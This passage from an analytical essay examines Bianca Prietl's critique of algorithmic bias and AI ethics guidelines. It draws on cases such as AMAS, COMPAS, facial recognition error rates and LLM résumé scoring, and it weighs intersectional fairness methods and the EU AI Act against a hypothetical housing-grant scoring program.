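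If the same thing happened at Google, Prietl is wrong about the pattern behind the result, because the shortage of women in leading positions did not contribute to it. She could still say that the system did what its makers intended and that women lost out. But the assumption that data mirror reality would explain little, and the auction would be the obvious place to intervene. Both studies also leave out the last step of the loop, since one used browser profiles instead of real job seekers, and Lambrecht and Tucker measured views and clicks, not careers.

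### When "error" is the right word

The cases differ so much that it helps to sort them by where the inequality enters. *Bias does not equal bias*, an article in *Internet Policy Review* that takes AMAS as its main case, distinguishes three kinds of bias:

- Purely technical bias is a systematic deviation of the data from reality that has nothing to do with social inequality, as when a sensor always reads too high.
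- Socio-technical bias is a deviation that structural inequality causes, for example when a collection of photographs contains few dark-skinned faces.
- Societal bias is present when the data depict an existing inequality correctly.

Prietl's objection to the word "error" is convincing for societal bias. It is weaker for the other two types of bias, where the data are wrong and someone could in principle correct them. The typology also assumes that data can be correct, which Prietl seems to concede in her remark about Amazon's program.

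| Case | Likely source of the unequal result | Type of bias |
|---|---|---|
| AMAS | Women with caring duties find work less often | Societal |
| COMPAS | Unequal living conditions, unequal policing, or both | Societal and perhaps socio-technical |
| Amazon | Past hiring decisions, or rare words treated as bad signs | Societal or a mistake in training |
| Google advertisements | Unknown, perhaps the price of reaching women | Societal, if price is the cause |
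| Body scanners | Models of only two kinds of body | Socio-technical |

Two cases in Prietl's 2024 article are easy to misclassify if judged quickly. One is Apple's credit card, which she writes rated women as less creditworthy, citing a 2019 newspaper article. That year, a well-known software entrepreneur had complained that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Many couples had expected equal terms because they shared their money, but the bank assessed each person's own credit record. The finding clears the bank of treating equally qualified women worse, but leaves open whether women more often have a thin credit record because the family's accounts are in the husband's name. That would be the kind of inequality Prietl has in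 mind.

Airport body scanners make an error when they mark a harmless body as suspicious. Prietl explains that security staff have to choose between male and female before a person steps in, and that the training data contain no other bodies. In the 2026 chapter, Prietl complains that people often call for more data to fix such cases. More scans alone would still leave staff with two options, so they would help only after someone had decided that the machine should recognise more than two kinds of body. For AMAS, more data would only make the measurement of women's disadvantage more exact.

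### Language models in hiring

Employers can now ask a language model to rate applicants without training a program on their own records. Prietl extends the argument to such models using the *Berufsinfomat*, a careers chatbot based on ChatGPT that the AMS launched in 2024. It recommended health care or creative work to a fictitious 25-year-old woman with a school-leaving certificate, and technical and commercial work to a man with an otherwise identical profile. Prietl explains that as long as women appear in digital texts more often as nurses than as software developers, a chatbot will link women with nursing unless its developers deliberately counteract this.

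Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, tested hiring more systematically. They had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied work experience, education, skills, and names that suggested a gender and race. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models gave women higher scores than men and gave Black men lower scores. At a given score cut-off, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

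The result for Black men is what one would expect if the models had absorbed old prejudices from their training texts. The result for women is the reverse of what Amazon's engineers found, and simple copying of the past cannot explain it. One possibility is that the developers trained the models to avoid sexism and overcorrected, but the experiment did not examine the training. Prietl's exception for developers who intervene is therefore important, because their corrections can apparently reverse a bias and may not reach every group. The study also supports the insistence on intersectionality, since a comparison of all men with all women would not have shown that Black men did worst.

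## Why Prietl finds ethics guidelines and fairness insufficient, and what should replace them

Around 2020, companies and governments often responded to reports of discriminatory programs by publishing ethics guidelines, which give developers rules meant to guarantee acceptable technology. By the summer of 2020, the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch had listed 160 worldwide, most published since 2018. Prietl argues in her 2021 article *Warum Ethikstandards nicht alles sind* ("Why ethics standards are not everything"), published in the journal *Behemoth*, that criticism based on ethics standards fails to deal with domination and helps to preserve it.

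### Sixteen initiatives

Prietl chose 16 initiatives from the inventory that differ in author (companies, state bodies, researchers, civil society), reach (national, international, global) and how binding they are (agreement, voluntary commitment, recommendation). Sociologists call this deliberate choice of contrasting cases theoretical sampling. If a company's code and an international agreement share a premise, it is probably not peculiar to one kind of author. She then asked what people can and cannot say or criticise about digital technology in the terms these documents use.

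The three criteria allow 36 combinations, which 16 documents cannot cover, and a sample chosen for contrast cannot show how common a premise is among all 160. Prietl also found the premises mostly in what the documents leave out, which is hard for readers to check because the article neither lists the 16 initiatives nor quotes from them. In the 2019 guidelines she mentions as an example of the genre, the European Commission's expert group tells developers to watch for "asymmetries of power or information", such as those between employers and workers. This passage does not refute her, since she claims only that power and inequality are not central topics. She also says that she is not judging AI ethics as a whole, and that researchers disagree about how much guidelines influence developers.

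### Three things the guidelines get wrong

Prietl first objects to how the guidelines understand action. Much Western moral philosophy judges an act by its intention and holds the individual responsible, and the guidelines likewise appeal to a developer who is free to choose the right thing. Prietl argues that people act within hierarchies they did not create, depend on what others do, and often follow habits without deliberating. Her example is a program for detecting skin cancer that works better on lighter skin because image collections over-represent people from the Global North, which can happen without anyone intending it. A guideline could still help patients by telling developers to test the program on darker skin. But if the collections stay unbalanced, the next team will face the same problem, and Prietl wants critics to address that existing imbalance too.

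She also finds that the guidelines treat problems as isolated faults, preferably ones with a technical fix. Many of their demands are easy to express mathematically, and some companies already sell tools for meeting them. Building better systems then looks like the only way forward, and nobody asks whether people want the system. In the case of AMAS, the Austrian program for job seekers, Prietl points to the combination of a policy of using welfare money more efficiently, a model that drew the lines between groups to maximise overall accuracy, and a labour market where mothers and older people had already struggled. She adds that such programs help to create social positions, such as the "hard to place" job seeker, as well as assigning people to them.

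This wider view makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Following Haraway and the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, Prietl treats the power to act as spread over many people and things. In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) report other researchers' warning that locating power in the technical system itself relieves its creators of responsibility. Prietl avoids the worst of this problem by naming companies and states as the dominant actors. Still, a rule addressed to a particular developer has the advantage of making clear who is responsible for following it.

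According to Prietl, the guidelines put transparency, security and reliability first. When they mention reducing inequality, they rarely explain what that would involve, and the explanations they do give usually amount to treating everyone alike. But people start from unequal positions. Prietl argues that even if COMPAS were equally accurate across racial groups, it would still rate more Black defendants as likely to reoffend, because racism has left more of them without work or qualifications. She also criticizes this idea of fairness for encouraging people to check for sexism, racism and age discrimination separately.

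### What single-category checks miss

Mirsch and colleagues give an example of how checking for gender and racial bias separately can fail. Suppose a program accepts every white man and every Black woman, and rejects every white woman and every Black man. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts half the applicants of each gender and half of each race, so both checks show equal acceptance rates.

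Prietl's example is image recognition, which has been less accurate for Black women than for white women or Black men. The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program misclassified 20 per cent of the women and 22 per cent of the people with darker skin, but 35 per cent of the women with darker skin.

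Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not examined. These were the error rates:

| Program | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
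| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

These figures are now out of date, but they are awkward for Prietl's argument. The companies named in the first study treated the problem as a fault and removed much of it in little more than a year. The other two companies' programs did about as badly as the first three had, which suggests publicity mattered more than good intentions. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 programs on a different task, judging whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though some of the most accurate programs showed little difference.

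In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering guesses about people's gender from their faces. The company had asked whether it should infer such things from a face at all, which is the kind of question Prietl finds missing from the guidelines. The error rate was by then no longer the main objection. However, Microsoft acted under its own internal ethics standard, so a voluntary standard can sometimes lead a company to give up a product.

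### Ethics washing and a different charge

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for adopting ethical commitments to look responsible and keep regulators away. Mona Sloane's *Inequality Is the Name of the Game* (2019), which Prietl cites, calls the hype around ethics "a smokescreen for carrying on with business as usual". Prietl shares this suspicion, and mentions an institute for AI ethics in Munich that Facebook helped fund and industry representatives' prominent role in writing the European Commission's guidelines.

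Prietl argues that a few companies and state bodies dominate data-based AI because it requires enormous resources and favours large operators. She calls ethics guidelines power-preserving because they direct attention to individual "black sheep" and leave this dominance intact. Her criticism applies whatever a company's motives are. Even a company that sincerely follows a good guideline, corrects its biased program and publishes how it works still owns the data and the computers, and still decides what the program is for. Independent authors and real penalties would do a lot about the separate problem of ethics washing, but they would not change who controls the technology.

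I think Prietl moves too quickly from saying that the guidelines leave power alone to saying that they preserve it. The second claim needs evidence that people would have challenged these companies more if the guidelines had not distracted them. Prietl relies on Foucault's view that the prevailing way of talking about a problem limits what people can demand. Later events only partly fit this view. European legislators referred to the expert group's guidelines in the AI Act, so the guidelines did not prevent binding rules, although they may have narrowed what the rules cover.

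### What Prietl proposes instead

Prietl makes her proposals in several texts. In the 2019 conference paper, she asks the promoters of big data to acknowledge the limits of their data, their position in relations of power and inequality, and how that position affects the technologies they design and the truths they claim. She also wants people to ask whose interests big data serves, which questions it can answer, and which solutions it favours.

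Prietl puts more weight on politics in the 2021 article, calling for the broadest possible debate about who takes part in developing a technology, for what purpose and in whose interest, and who gains or loses when others use it. She argues that developers should give up the idea of neutral technology and work deliberately to reduce social hierarchies, and that whether a society wants a given technology at all should remain an open question.

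In *Hat Künstliche Intelligenz ein Geschlecht?*, a 2024 article for the Swiss journal *Frauenfragen*, Prietl makes four recommendations:

1. Governments should continue to strengthen women's technical skills and diversify the workforce in technical occupations.
2. Better AI needs better data, which does not automatically mean more data. People should weigh who controls the data, what they are for, and what risks of surveillance they bring.
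3. People should question promises that new technology leads directly to social progress or to truth.
4. Society should debate which technologies to use, for what and at what price, including the ecological cost.

The call for skills in Prietl's first recommendation fits poorly with her own evidence. Women hold fewer than a quarter of the jobs in data science and AI worldwide, and more often do the less prestigious work, such as cleaning data. Yet Prietl reports that they have higher formal qualifications than their male colleagues across all sectors and levels. More training will not help much if employers already undervalue the training women have. The call to diversify the workforce addresses the problem more directly, but she does not say how employers should do it.

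She is similarly brief about how a developer would reduce hierarchies. In *Algorithmische Entscheidungsfindung aus der Gleichstellungsperspektive*, Lütz (2023) suggests that a recruiting program could automatically advance a certain number of applicants of the under-represented sex to the next round, such as women at an AI company or men at a kindergarten. He argues that European law permits measures that make it easier to get an interview, citing a case about a rule in the German state of Hesse. Such a program would deliberately treat men and women differently, which is roughly what Prietl's criticism of equal treatment implies a developer should do.

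### A score for housing grants

Imagine a city that can pay 1,000 emergency grants to households at risk of losing their homes and receives 3,000 applications. Caseworkers choose the recipients now. A contractor offers two scoring programs. Program A learns from court records of evictions. Program B also uses records from advice centres, because people who sublet informally or stay with acquaintances can lose their home without a court hearing. Suppose a trial shows how many households would receive a grant and would have lost their home without it:

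| | With a lease | Without a lease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers today | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Program A | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Program B | 450 | 200 | 650 |

Prietl's question about the limits of the data exposes the gap in the court records. Her question about who benefits points to the contractor and to the landlords, whose unpaid rent the grants would cover. Asking about surveillance reveals a risk of Program B that the table omits, since the advice centres may hold the addresses of women who have fled violent partners. And if the city asks whether to build anything, it may notice that the contractor's fee would pay for more grants.

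But the city still has to choose. If people without a lease are worse off in general, the aim of reducing hierarchies favours Program B, even though 50 more households would lose their homes than under Program A. Prietl does not say whether 50 is acceptable, or whether 5 or 300 would be. Some of the households with a lease will be disabled pensioners, and intersectionality provides no fixed order for ranking their disadvantage against that of a migrant without a lease. A public debate might not settle the matter either, because Prietl does not specify who should take part or who decides when people disagree, and a majority might want to exclude migrants altogether.

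Prietl could reply that a formula for such choices would be another technical answer to a political question. I think this is right, and most political theories would not produce a number here either. But this reply gives little help to the official who has to sign or refuse the contract.

### Can algorithms expose discrimination?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors from economics and law defend algorithms by comparing them with human decision-makers, a comparison Prietl hardly discusses. They argue that investigators can examine an algorithm much more closely than a person, who may lie about their reasons for discriminating or not know them. Investigators can change one feature of an applicant and see whether the score changes. They can also find out which data the developers used and which outcome they chose to predict, and so trace a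 gap between groups to its source.

In the housing example, an investigator could establish that Program A neglects people without a lease because the developers chose recorded evictions as the outcome. Nobody could determine as precisely why the caseworkers had reached only 150 of these households. AMAS also supports the argument, since critics could read the deduction for women in a published document. But the advantage depends on access, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store everything, including the training data. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

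They also show that fairness researchers do not simply want equal treatment. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for Black pupils than they deserve. A program can correct for this only if it has data on the applicants' race, because it can then detect that Black students do better at college than their letters suggest. Treating the letters unequally then makes the result fairer. Prietl's criticism may hold for the guidelines she read, but it does not apply to this research.

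The remaining disagreement is about structural disadvantage. For Kleinberg and colleagues, an investigation may find that a gap results from conditions outside the decision process, such as badly funded schools, and the decision-maker may then be cleared. Prietl's criticism begins with those conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues do take them into account, since they want institutions to state openly how much predicted performance they would give up to admit more minority students. They also estimate that an algorithm for pre-trial release in New York could in principle let the city jail 42 per cent fewer people without increasing crime, and that Black and Hispanic people would benefit most. That would be a large gain for people at the bottom of a hierarchy, though the algorithm would not address why so many of them are arrested.

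### Tests for overlapping groups

Fairness researchers have also responded to the problem of overlapping categories, and Mirsch and colleagues survey several methods. American regulators use a rule of thumb that each group's success rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. One method extends this rule to combinations of categories, such as older migrant women. If half of the most successful group received a housing grant, at least 40 per cent of every other group, including each combination, would have to receive one. Another method makes the result for the worst-off combination as good as possible.

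Unlike Prietl's questions, these tests give a clear answer, but they need enough people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no entry for disability make 80 combinations. With 3,000 applicants, each combination would have an average of 37.5 people, and some would have one or none. If the city tested only the large groups, it would overlook the small ones, whose members are often the most marginalised. A comparison of eleven methods for improving fairness also found that helping one group can make things worse for groups the developers did not consider.

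### Ten aims for developers

Mirsch and colleagues, who work at RWTH Aachen and in Eindhoven, try to turn the structural criticism into guidance for developers. They build on Ben Green's distinction between formal fairness, which judges everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, and substantive fairness, which also considers the social conditions behind the decision. Mirsch and colleagues set out ten aims, which they sort into four groups:

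- **Knowledge:** question the assumed neutrality of decisions, state one's own position, and name oppression precisely where others speak of "bias".
- **Categories:** question what social categories mean, and do not rank forms of oppression.
- **Context:** map relations of power, expect small technical changes to affect groups differently, match the system's purpose to its setting and effects, and examine privilege as well as disadvantage.
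- **Change:** use algorithms to advance justice as well as criticising them.

Much of this resembles Prietl's proposals, but it adds specific methods. Developers could publish a statement of their position with the documentation, and affected communities could get a veto over the use of their data. Evaluators should track a system's effects over time. In one study of a labour market programme, the allocation of places looked fair by the chosen criteria, but unemployment did not fall afterwards because the model had underestimated women's risk of staying out of work.

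Mirsch and colleagues also say more about when not to use a system. They do not expect a system to abolish oppression, but they say its use must not reinforce or intensify oppression. By this standard, the city should reject Program A, which reaches fewer households without a lease than the caseworkers do, and could accept Program B if it can protect the advice centres' records. Applying the standard gives the city an answer, which Prietl's questions did not, but the city would have to give up the program that saves the most homes. Mirsch and colleagues also tell developers to start with the most disadvantaged people, though identifying them seems to require some ranking of disadvantage. They call their aims minimal requirements and admit that meeting them is often complex and costly.

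### What the law has added

The guidelines Prietl studied were mostly voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026. Legislators have thus decided that no one should use AI systems at all for a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring.

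The housing score would probably belong to the next category, high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that scores people's eligibility for social housing or unemployment benefits, and a system can count as high-risk even if a caseworker makes the final decision. The rules for this category were due to apply in August 2026, but that July legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

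Once the rules apply, a public body will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 27* text, the city would have to describe which groups the score is likely to affect, what specific harm it could do to them, how people will oversee it, and how applicants can complain. It would then have to send the results to the supervisory authority. The city would therefore have to answer part of Prietl's question about whom a system disadvantages. But the article does not require the city to consult the people affected or to explain why it needs a score.

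The 2026 amendments also affect the tests for overlapping groups. A city that does not know its applicants' ethnic origin cannot check whether a program disadvantages migrant women. Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and the European Union has extended this permission to the organisations that use the systems, though only where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The city could therefore learn more about whom its program harms, but it would have to hold the kind of data about vulnerable people that Prietl wants societies to think carefully before collecting.
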